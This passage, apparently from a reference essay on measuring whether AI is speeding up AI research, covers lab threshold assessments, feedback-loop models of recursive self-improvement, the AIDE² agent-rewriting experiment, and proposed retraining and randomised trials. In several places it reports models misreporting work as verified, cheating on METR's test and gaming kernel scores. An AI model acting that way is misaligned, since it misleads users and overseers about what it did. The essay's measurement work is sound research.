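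This kind of test is also slow. If progress doubled from the old pace of 13.6 points a year, the extra progress would take about three and a half months to reach 4 points, roughly the margin of error on Mythos 5's score. Anthropic wants its threshold to give warning early in a feedback loop, but the company might already have trained another model by the time the AECI could show a doubling.

### Other evidence in the June assessment

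Anthropic also measures internally how much AI speeds up its work, combining productivity estimates with data on usage and output. In June it concluded that AI had produced a meaningful speedup, but one well short of a sustained doubling of overall progress. Most of the speedup was in engineering rather than research judgement. Anthropic has published some of these measures but withholds others for competitive reasons, so readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

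Anthropic's automated research tests also showed progress on the existing trend. However, the company found that scores on its training-speed task had depended partly on which processor each run used. When it repeated the test on a fixed processor, the speedup for Opus 4.7 rose from 35-fold to 51-fold. Mythos Preview averaged 61-fold and Mythos 5 averaged 70-fold. The correction to Opus 4.7's score was large enough to make it hard to detect a change of pace from a few models.

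METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and METR found the results consistent with roughly on-trend improvement. But the tasks weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said that to be more confident it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

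### Whether AI can replace the researchers

Anthropic places its models below the threshold mainly because it judges that they aren't close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. For Mythos Preview, the executive responsible for the policy judged this after talking to staff and observing their work. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and another four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion about Mythos Preview than it had been for any earlier model.

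In one example of the sort of weakness that staff described, a user asked whether Anthropic's interface would accept two user messages in a row. Mythos Preview first answered yes, then changed its answer to a firm no, citing outdated documentation from memory. It ran a test only when the user told it to, and the test showed that its first answer had been right. A competent engineer would probably have run the test first.

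Anthropic looked for similar failures in 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5. In 41 cases, the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. While monitoring one software release, the model checked for only one type of error and declared the release healthy, then later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20.

These failures are good evidence that the model can't work unsupervised as a senior researcher, but much weaker evidence about whether it speeds up research. A model that misleads its user in 5% of sessions could still save far more time than it wastes if people catch the mistakes. Anthropic says narrow abilities could dramatically speed up research without replacing most researchers, but considers this unlikely. Because it already devotes so much talent and compute to improving its models, it expects that doubling the pace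 would require very broad abilities or extraordinary specialised ones.

Later assessments reached the same conclusion. In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was about as capable at research as Mythos 5, was not close to replacing research staff, and had not caused a dramatic acceleration. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, so we can't tell from it whether frontier capabilities were improving faster.

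On 1 September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as well below the level of its human researchers and engineers, and continued to rate the risk from automated AI research as low. An outside review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, calls Fable 5.1 the most capable public model at its release by a healthy margin. That lead is compatible with Anthropic's conclusion, since a company can be ahead for reasons other than AI research.

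### OpenAI's threshold and tests

OpenAI assesses self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, which could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's High level requires only that AI help researchers, while Anthropic's threshold requires that it either replace them or dramatically speed up progress.

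OpenAI found in July 2026 that no GPT-5.6 model reached High. It had already replaced some of its older tests because models were getting close to the maximum score or because some questions had no solution under the test conditions. The new suite has five parts, in which models fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's internal experiments, write kernels for the company's own hardware, speed up a small training run, post-train small models in five hours each, and compete on data-science problems.

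The bug-fixing test is probably the most relevant to everyday research, because each bug originally took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol did meaningfully better on it than GPT-5.5. Sol also improved on GPT-5.5 in the post-training test, but it often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and sometimes optimised too narrowly for the evaluation at higher effort levels.

OpenAI also cited METR, which judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Full automation is a much higher threshold than High, so a model could fall short of it and still qualify as High. METR had found that Sol cheated unusually often on its time-horizon test, so it didn't consider the result a robust measure of Sol's abilities. METR based its judgement on other tests and on incident reports from OpenAI.

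GPT-6 Astra came closer to the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05% on the bug-fixing test, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI says this is still below the score it would treat as a sign of High capability. Since only nine bugs remain, the test can't measure much further improvement. Astra also sped up the small training run more than Sol did, though OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show it can design and run frontier-scale pretraining.

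All five tests measure what a model can do on its own, not whether OpenAI's models are improving faster. A model that fixes 32 of 41 difficult bugs could save researchers a lot of time, but the score doesn't measure how much time they save or how many extra experiments they run as a result. OpenAI's finding that Astra falls below a capability threshold is therefore not an estimate of how much AI-run research contributed to Astra.

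## When AI-made improvements feed the next round

The speedup that AI brings to research could also compound, depending on how much each AI-made improvement helps the AI systems that do the next round of research.

Suppose an AI system finds a faster kernel that cuts training time by 1%. If the next model is no better at research, the 1% is a one-time contribution. If the next model is a slightly better researcher, it finds a little more than its predecessor would have, and there is a loop. But the easy improvements are gone by then, so a weak loop fades, and the company's progress would still slow down with the same staff and chips. If the loop is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*.

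### Competing uses of "recursive self-improvement"

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for all of these cases. According to a note by two researchers at METR, Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to better models, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) records that Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic essay, later called this the "maximalist" version and contrasted it with a "prosaic" one, in which productivity gains at AI companies compound. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) even includes cases where people do almost all the work and the gains soon fizzle out. One company can therefore announce recursive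 self-improvement while another says it hasn't arrived, even if they agree on the facts.

Full automation also wouldn't necessarily lead to self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues point out that improvements could become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. An intelligence explosion is therefore not certain, contrary to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

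### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation. Write *A* for software efficiency and *R* for research effort. In a simple version, each year's research adds *R*^λ × *A*^φ to *A*, where λ measures how much extra effort helps and φ measures how past progress affects new discoveries. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

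growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ / *A*^(1−φ)

In industries from farming to semiconductors, φ is well below 1. The denominator therefore grows as *A* grows, and progress slows unless research effort keeps rising. If staff and chips stay fixed, effort can rise only if better software makes the AI systems doing the research more capable.

When *A* rises by 1%, the denominator rises by about (1 − φ)%. Growth speeds up only if the numerator rises by more, which requires

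λ × (percentage rise in *R*) > 1 − φ

The rise in *R* happens in two stages, since more efficient software makes models more capable, and more capable models do more research. Writing the two stages separately and dividing both sides by 1 − φ gives the condition:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

The return to research is λ / (1 − φ). The strength of the loop is the whole product, and the loop sustains acceleration if that product is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

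### What the calibration implies

If software progress has been steady, the return to research equals the logarithmic growth of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For the response of capability, they use 6.5 ECI points for each factor of *e* in software efficiency, the same as for training compute. The loop therefore sustains acceleration if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than

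1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 15%

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. On these assumptions, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research effort by 15%.

The actual response is the least certain of the three factors. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI coding tools. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

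Even this estimate is probably too high. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and it comes from Mythos Preview, which is more capable than Opus 4.8, so the gain should be spread over more than 16 points. The figure also covers only researchers' output, so with a labour elasticity of a third, it raises research effort 1.6-fold. That is about 3% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.19.

However, uplift may have grown faster recently than the average over all 16 points. If it had reached only 1.5 after the first ten points and then climbed to 4 over the last six, each of those six would have been worth about 16%, just above the threshold. Uplift also leaves out research that AI agents do on their own.

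Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the response, based on spending. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more AI workers. If AI workers account for a tenth of research spending, each point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. For each point to add 15%, AI workers would have to account for at least half of research spending. According to a chart from OpenAI that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the median researcher spent roughly $600 a day on coding agents in late August 2026, up from almost nothing in February. That is about $150,000 per working year, probably far less than half of what OpenAI spends on research per researcher, given its budget for experiments.

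### If software progress is faster than threefold

The assumed return to research depends on software progress of threefold a year, while the best guess of Anson Ho at Epoch AI is tenfold. The table shows how the result changes if research effort still triples each year.

| Software progress per year | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength at 9% per point | Loop strength at 3% per point |
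|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.6 | 24% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 7× | 1.8 | 9% | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 | 0.39 |
| 50× | 3.6 | 4% | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The conclusion reverses at about sevenfold progress a year if each point is worth 9%, but it doesn't reverse anywhere in Ho's range if each point is worth 3%.

However, the numbers in the calibration aren't independent. At 6.5 points per factor of *e*, sevenfold software progress would by itself add nearly 13 ECI points a year. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from all causes between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, so growth in training compute would have contributed almost nothing. That is possible, since Ho thinks capabilities recently improved without much growth in training compute. But if the true slope is lower than 6.5, the threshold goes back up.

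If AI systems took over all of the research, better software would let the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, and the outcome would depend only on the return to research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for this return in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the return stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. They judge that productivity gains from AI haven't reached the threshold yet but are probably approaching it.

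### Rapid progress and self-amplifying progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by a different route. The model borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which epidemiologists use for the number of new infections that each infection causes. For AI research it is

χ × *a* / σ

In the reproduction number, χ*a*/σ, *a* is how much a small gain in capability would raise research productivity if there were no bottlenecks, χ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next model after testing, review and training, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could make research 6% more productive, half of that benefit reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 4% harder. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 6 / 4 = 0.75, so each round's gain is smaller than the last. If the company speeds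 up its code review so that 80% of the benefit reaches the next model, the number rises to 1.2 and each round's gain is larger than the last, even though the AI system is no more capable than before.

In Burtsev's basic model, the reproduction number doesn't depend on how many chips and researchers a company has. Doubling both speeds up progress but also brings on the difficulties sooner, which leaves the number unchanged. A company can therefore progress very quickly with a reproduction number below 1, or its number can pass 1 while its progress still looks ordinary. This is a problem for tests like Anthropic's, because a straight capability trend doesn't rule out a feedback loop that has only just begun to amplify.

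The time each cycle takes also limits the speed. However much research a company does, a small lead can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and Burtsev's assumed delay of six months, the lead grows at most 1.44-fold a year. Ord points out that the most extreme scenarios, in which capability heads towards infinity at a finite date, require the time per cycle to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without this.

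A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress substantially. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number never reaches 1, yet AI reaches an advanced milestone after 74 years instead of 96. Nobody has measured most of the simulation's parameters, so Burtsev chose illustrative values, and the comparison is more meaningful than either number.

Burtsev also shows why a measurement at one company could miss the loop. Suppose each of two companies has an internal reproduction number of 0.7, but also gets 0.4 from the other's advances, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Neither would sustain amplification alone, but together they would, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

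### An agent that rewrites another agent

The company Weco AI has tested part of such a loop directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which an outer agent repeatedly rewrites the code of an inner research agent. The inner agent has a fixed budget for improving programs for machine learning, algorithm design and agent software. AIDE² then grades the results on data the inner agent can't see, and keeps a rewrite of the agent only if its grade is higher than the best so far.

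The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner agent used Google's Gemini 3 Flash throughout, so any gain had to come from the scaffold, also called the harness. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and AIDE² accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. In two repeat runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

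Picking the highest of many noisy grades exaggerates the gain, so Srikanth and colleagues also ran the agents on four benchmarks they had not used for selection.

| Benchmark | Limit per run | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | $5 | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | $5 | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
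| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 100 steps | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | $15 | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly improved on the starting one. Its lead over the human-built agent is convincing on ALE-Bench but small compared with the margin of error on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The large difference on WeatherBench 2 comes from three runs of a single task.

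Much of the improvement seems to come from sensible engineering. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put its entire history into every prompt. The final agent pursued several strategies at once and worked from a short summary, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. On a separate set of kernel tasks, it also gamed its score in 32% of cases, compared with 55% for the starting agent and 39% for the human-built one. With only 38 cases, the gap between the final agent and the human-built one is just three cases.

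The AIDE² experiment is good evidence that AI-run search can improve a research agent and that the gains carry over to new tasks. It is much weaker evidence of a loop, which would require the improved agent to also be better at improving research agents. The outer agent in the main run was always Weco's human-built one, so the agent making the improvements never improved itself. Srikanth and colleagues tested for a loop by putting the best agent from the first half of the run in the outer role. Over three runs of 50 steps each, it reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent. They call the result inconclusive, and more runs would have cost too much.

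Better harnesses may also matter less as models improve. With a larger budget of $20 per run, the final harness made little difference to Claude Fable 5 on MLE-Bench, though it still helped on ALE-Bench.

### Brakes on the loop

A loop that accelerates at first can still stall, partly because many software improvements have had their full effect only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either software efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute stays at 10 units, raising software efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further adds nothing. If, for example, half of the assumed software progress depended on growing compute, the return to research in the calibration would fall to 0.5, and each ECI point would have to raise research effort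 by 31%.

The reply is that researchers may have found improvements of this kind because they expected bigger training runs. AI systems limited to fixed compute might look for methods that suit it, as academic laboratories do. Better data might also help without larger runs. Ho finds these replies plausible but expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a year of automating AI research at about 15%.

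Limited compute for experiments also slows progress, since extra AI researchers achieve less if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Training takes time too, and a single run can last three months or more. However, Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a company could keep improving the same model through post-training instead of starting again.

The loop might also accelerate only *narrow* capability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the abilities that help to improve algorithms, and not *broad* capability, which affects the wider economy. AI systems could become extraordinarily good at speeding up code, where a program can check the result, without getting much better at running a business or judging a research programme. That would still satisfy the condition, because only narrow capability feeds back into research. But progress in narrow capability can also improve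 broad capability, for instance if AI systems discover a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

Amdahl's law applies within AI research too. If AI systems can improve only a process that uses half of a training run's compute, they can at most halve the total. Kernel improvements are also limited by the chip's maximum capacity. Other kinds of efficiency have much more room to improve, since the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error has fallen about 700-fold since 2019.

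The scoring system can also limit progress. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a University of Cambridge paper written with Nvidia and Flower Labs, explains that agents that edit their own code slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. It proposes a method to get past this limit.

The evidence for each of these brakes is too weak to settle the matter. The two METR researchers, who also co-wrote the paper with the calibration, call their numbers "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

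### The slower loop through revenue

Better models also bring in money, which buys chips and data for the next ones. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but outside investment pays for much of their spending. The loop therefore depends heavily on investors' expectations. In July 2026, for example, the company Recursive agreed to spend $410 million on cloud computing for its automated research system, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026). Its chief executive predicted that its research advantage "will compound", but this is a promotional claim and not a measured result.

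This loop is slower than the one through software because making chips and building data centres takes time, whereas a company can use a better model almost immediately. But in Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of the two loops add together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56 and the loops through revenue contribute another 0.5, the total is 1.06 and progress accelerates, although neither would be enough alone. The 0.5 is illustrative because nobody has measured the real figure.

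In a simple decomposition, the gains from the revenue loop count as compute gains. Suppose that without AI-run research, a company's training compute would have grown fourfold in a year and its software efficiency threefold. With AI-run research, software efficiency grows 3.5-fold, and the better models attract enough money for training compute to grow fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, AI-run research accounts for about 5% of the growth in effective compute if we count only the extra software progress, and about 13% if we also count the extra training compute.

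AI systems can also give a company more compute for the same money. In Anthropic's video for investors, which Willison transcribed, the company says that bringing in a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months. Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days, with almost no human help. If this lets Anthropic train on chips it would otherwise have had to leave to rivals, the benefit will be counted as growth in training compute, even though an AI system did the work.

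## The ablation evidence a lab would need to publish

An AI company can study its own use of AI far better than outsiders can, because it has the training recipes, the chips and the staff to run experiments. The evidence it would need to publish depends on what it claims.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "AI contributed" | The finished model relies on changes that AI systems found | A log of changes, and retraining without the AI-found ones |
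| "AI caused this share of the gain" | Without AI, the model would have been worse by this amount | The same, plus a test of what people would have found instead |
| "AI sped up progress" | The same staff and chips improve models faster with AI than without it | A trial that assigns AI access at random |
| "The loop is closing" | Better research models speed up progress by more than growing difficulty slows it down | A comparison of successors built with older and newer research models |

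Five designs would supply this evidence. The retraining test, the swap of research models and the log are this reference's own proposals, though the log extends ideas from Chan and colleagues. The test of what people would have found adapts METR's expenditure horizon, and the randomised trial adapts a proposal by Cunningham and colleagues. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

### A log of every change

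The log would have an entry for each change the company tried in its training recipe, such as a data filter, an optimiser setting or a new set of reinforcement learning tasks. Each entry would name the person or AI version that proposed the change, designed the experiment, ran it and approved the result. It would also list the staff time and compute used, and any earlier work the change built on. Without a record of earlier work, Claude Code's speedrun record would look like a purely AI discovery, although it used an optimiser that a human contestant had published. The log should also include failed attempts, because the staff time and compute they used were part of the search for the changes that worked.

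Staff should fill in the log as they work, because credit is hard to assign afterwards, as Anthropic found with early claims about Mythos Preview. Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short survey to existing approvals, such as the sign-off for a training run. The survey would ask whether an AI system generated the options that people chose from, analysed the data, or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. They warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. A company that sells research agents, however, has an incentive to overstate it.

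With a log like this, a company could separate AI assistance from AI-run experimentation. For example, it might report that AI systems proposed 30% of the changes it adopted but chose the next experiment in only 5% of cases. It couldn't tell from the log how much any change helped, or whether people would have made it themselves a month later.

Writing 10,000 log entries at five minutes each would take only about 830 hours, or roughly half of one person's working year. The bigger problem is that a complete log would be close to a recipe for the model. A company could publish only the totals and let an outside reviewer check a random sample of entries.

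### Retraining without the AI-found changes

The company can use the log to undo every change that an AI system found in the recipe for its newest model, then train the model again. The drop in score measures how much the model relies on those changes.

The company should undo the AI-found changes together, because savings measured one change at a time can greatly overstate the combined effect, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' transformer ablations. It also needs to retune the recipe after undoing the changes, or settings chosen to suit them will make the older version look worse than it is.

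The lab needs to run each recipe several times with different random seeds. If the scores of runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between one run of each recipe has a standard error of 1.4 points. Four runs of each recipe reduce that to 0.7. The lab should use benchmarks that nobody used to select the changes, since selection favours lucky results.

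"Equal compute" can mean equal FLOP or equal chip time. A faster kernel like AlphaEvolve's lets the same chips do more training in the same time, but a comparison at equal FLOP leaves out that benefit. The company should therefore run the test both ways. The difference between the two results is what AI contributed by raising training compute.

Results from small runs may not hold in large ones. Chan and colleagues raise this problem for any measure of efficiency, citing the transformer, whose advantage over older networks grows with scale. Testing at several scales helps. Suppose the AI-found changes cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 in runs 0.01% of the size of the final run, 1.3 at 0.1%, and 1.4 at 1%. If the trend continued, the factor would be 1.5 at 10% and 1.6 at full size. The company could publish the prediction for 10% and then train one pair of models at that size. A result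 near 1.5 would make the full-size estimate believable, while a result of 1.1 would show that the trend had not continued.

Changes to post-training are easier to test, because the versions with and without the change can start from the same pretrained model. But some benefits, such as keeping a very large run from crashing, may appear only in runs that are too expensive for the company to repeat.

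Expense is a weaker objection to this test than it seems, because the test would use about 30% of the final run's compute. Four runs of both recipes at each of the three smaller sizes would use about 9%, the pair at the 10% size would add 20%, and ten runs at the 0.1% size to retune the reverted recipe would add another 1%. OpenAI's final training runs were about a tenth of its research and development compute spending in 2024. If that ratio still holds, running this test for every released model would cost about 3% of the research and development compute budget. Retraining at full size would cost more than three times as much.

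The test doesn't measure AI's help with changes that people proposed. If Claude wrote the code for a researcher's idea, the idea stays in both recipes. The test also can't cleanly separate AI and human contributions when a later human discovery depends on an earlier AI-found change, because undoing the AI-found change breaks the human discovery. The company could report a range by first undoing only the AI-found changes that nothing else depends on, and then undoing all AI-found changes and everything that builds on them.

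### What people would have found instead

The gain measured by even a perfect retraining test includes AI discoveries that people would have made anyway. To correct for this, the company can give human researchers the reverted recipe and the budget that the AI systems used, then measure how much of the lost performance they recover. The budget should include research inference, experiment compute and the time staff spent supervising the AI systems.

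Suppose the company trains four versions with the same compute:

| Recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| Last year's recipe | 50 |
| New recipe without the AI-found changes | 60 |
| New recipe with people's replacements for those changes | 67 |
| New recipe with the AI-found changes | 70 |

Removing the AI-found changes loses 10 points, which is half of the year's 20-point gain. But people working with the same budget recover 7 of those points, so AI's causal contribution is

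10 − 7 = 3 points

or 15% of the gain. A company that published only the retraining test could truthfully write that half of the gain came from AI discoveries, and most readers would conclude that its model would have improved half as much without AI.

A small difference like this is hard to measure precisely. If the scores of 67 and 70 each have a standard error of 1 point, the 95% interval for AI's contribution runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 points. That interval doesn't include variation between groups of researchers. A better group might have recovered 9 points, leaving AI with 1, so the company would need to repeat the test with several groups. AI's contribution can also be negative, if people would have made better use of the money.

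The answer also depends on whether people get the same budget as the AI systems or the same amount of time. People might need six months to recover the 7 points, while the AI systems took six weeks. If people would have recovered only 4 points in six weeks, AI's contribution at that date is 6 points. A company should publish both figures, because the equal-budget figure shows value for money and the equal-time figure shows speed.

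METR's NanoGPT study is the closest published example, although it estimated the human baseline from interviews and past records instead of hiring a new group. A company could do the same with its own project records at little cost. METR also describes how to express the agents' contribution in dollars. The company spends money on agents until another dollar would achieve more if spent on people, then works out what the same progress would have cost with human labour. If the agents cost $2,000 to reach a point that would have cost $5,000 with human labour, they have saved $3,000.

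METR's method works best when progress is steady and easy to measure. If people usually make one breakthrough after months of little progress, a six-week replacement test will probably miss it and overstate AI's contribution. People who have already seen the changes AI found will bias the test toward understating AI's contribution, because they can copy them. The company would therefore need researchers from other projects or from outside, which adds to the cost. Because it would be paying for much of the same research twice, it might test only a random sample of problems from the log.

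### Random assignment of AI access and compute

None of this measures how much AI helps people throughout their work. To measure that, a company needs to compare similar research teams with different access to AI.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute, to find out how well one can replace the other. The version here randomises access to AI instead of the number of researchers, which makes four groups. After three months, the company measures how far each team has cut the compute needed to reach a fixed score. The results might look like this:

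| | Normal experiment compute | Double experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Older AI model | 10% | 12% |
| Newest AI model | 15% | 24% |

The newest model makes progress 1.5 times as fast with normal compute and twice as fast with double compute. If labour and compute followed the square-root rule, AI help would multiply progress by the same factor in both columns. The larger factor in the second column would be evidence that labour and compute are complements, and that a shortage of chips is limiting the benefit of AI. Whitfill and Wu's data couldn't settle whether the two are complements.

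Both rows of the table include AI because many people would object that no team still works without it. METR ran into this problem in its later trial, when developers held back the tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Giving half of the teams last year's model is much less disruptive than taking AI away, and it measures the benefit of the newer model's extra capability, which Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to test. But the result leaves out whatever last year's model already contributed. To estimate that part, a few teams could work without AI for a few weeks at a time, although researchers who are out of practice might do worse than they would have in 2023.

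A harder problem is the number of teams needed. If equally resourced teams typically differ in output by a factor of about 1.6, a company would need about 48 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold effect of AI. It would need nearly 400 to have the same chance of detecting the difference between a 1.5-fold effect in one column and a twofold effect in the other. Moving each team through several of the conditions would reduce the number, because the company could compare each team with itself.

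Teams also share code and ideas. If a team with the newest model speeds up a shared tool, the other teams benefit too, so the trial underestimates the effect. Some benefits might also take longer than three months to appear.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a much easier substitute, which is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Suppose a manager answers 1.3, 1.3 and 2 times as much. The first two answers multiply to about 1.7. They would multiply to 2 if labour and compute followed the square-root rule, so the lower figure suggests that labour and compute are complements. A survey like this takes an afternoon, but it has all the weaknesses of self-reports.

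Chan and colleagues propose a related trial that would compare people, AI systems, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. METR thinks comparing people with and without AI on a frontier problem would be very informative but difficult to organise. Short tasks are easier to randomise than whole projects, but they leave out most of the work of deciding what to study.

### Swapping the research model

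A trial of AI access can show that AI speeds up research without showing that the gains compound. To test whether a new model more than offsets the growing difficulty of further progress, a company could give research groups the same staff, chips and budget, and vary only the AI model that assists them. It would then train each group's successor model with the same compute.

It would need three groups:

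| Starting recipe | AI research model | Gain in the successor after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 8 points |
| New | Old | 6 points |
| New | New | 7 points |

With the old research model, starting from the new recipe cuts the gain from 8 points to 6, because the recipe already includes the easier improvements. The new research model raises the gain to 7, which makes up for about half of the added difficulty, so gains still shrink from one round to the next. If the third group had gained 9 points instead of 7, the new model would have more than offset the added difficulty, and progress would have sped up with no extra staff or chips.

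This comparison estimates the quantities in Burtsev's reproduction number, which he thinks companies should measure directly over successive development cycles. He also wants to know how much of the potential benefit gets through testing and training into the next model. The log would help measure this because it would include the AI-found improvements that the company never used.

The successors should also take a test of research ability, because a model that is better at mathematics but no better at research doesn't continue the loop. Weco tried a small experiment of this type, using an improved agent to improve other agents, but the result was inconclusive.

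Contamination could make the loop look stronger than it is. The new research model may have trained on text or code describing methods invented after the old model was trained, in which case it would be reproducing known improvements instead of finding new ones. Running the experiment once also can't show whether the loop will strengthen or weaken in later generations, and it leaves out the effects of extra revenue and of ideas from other companies.

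This is the most expensive of the five designs. It requires three research programmes running in parallel for months, two of them with an outdated model or recipe. A company could run it on small models first, but would then learn only about improvements that can be tested on small models. By the time the results came in, the company would probably have moved on to a newer model.

### What companies publish and what is missing

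Companies already have much of the simpler data. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, grouped into experiments, staff surveys, monitoring of daily work, and organisational records. They consider compute's share of research spending highly feasible to report, because companies keep the figures for budgets and tax. They also propose software that tracks how researchers divide their time between doing research and directing or checking AI systems.

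Many of these metrics measure automation or human oversight, so they can't establish what caused a gain. Compute's share of spending rises when AI replaces staff, but also when a company pays for a bigger training run. Chan and colleagues also point out that one remaining human task could hold back an otherwise automated process. The metrics would then show a great deal of automation with little acceleration. Automating that last task would barely change the metrics but could speed up progress dramatically.

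Cunningham and colleagues ask for data to fill the gaps in their model of the improvement loop. They consider the biggest unknowns to be how fast software efficiency grows inside companies; how companies divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and inference; and how much AI contributes, measured directly (for example, as the share of technical advances it produces). In a separate note for METR, two of the co-authors say companies released a lot of useful data in the previous six months but think they could release much more.

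| Evidence | What leading companies publish | What is missing | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Little for models since 2024 | Pretraining and post-training compute for each model | Cunningham and colleagues; Chan and colleagues |
| Research inference | Growth in its share at OpenAI, without the share itself | Amounts by type of research, over time | Both |
| Research staff | Few breakdowns | Researchers and engineers, by seniority | Both |
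| AI's role in discoveries | Shares of code, and selected successes | Who proposed and chose experiments, including failures | Both, in part |
| Uplift | Mostly staff estimates | Randomised trials | Both |
| Software efficiency | Selected improvements | Yearly gains measured at several scales | Both, in part |
| Score without AI-found changes | No known results | Retraining at several scales | Neither |
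| What people would have found | No known results for released models | Human results on the same budget | Cunningham and colleagues, in part |
| Successor built with an older research model | No known results | A swap of research models | Neither |

The first three rows would help outsiders better estimate software progress and how much research effort has grown. But even complete figures for compute and staff wouldn't show what the model would have been like without AI's help. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measure of efficiency, which can't separate better algorithms from better data or larger scale. The retraining and replacement tests are needed to estimate AI's share of the gain.

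### Secrecy and confidential review

The strongest objection to publishing all this is the need for secrecy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions of METR's November assessment by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is serious for anyone who worries about the speed of AI progress, because if a lab published a log showing that AI-run research on training data produced most of the gains, every competitor would know where to put its agents.

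That argument applies to some figures more than others. A company could report that removing AI-found changes loses 10 points and that people recover 7 without revealing what any of the changes were. It could also publish how much training compute grew from one model to the next without giving either amount. For more sensitive data, such as the full division of compute, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry.

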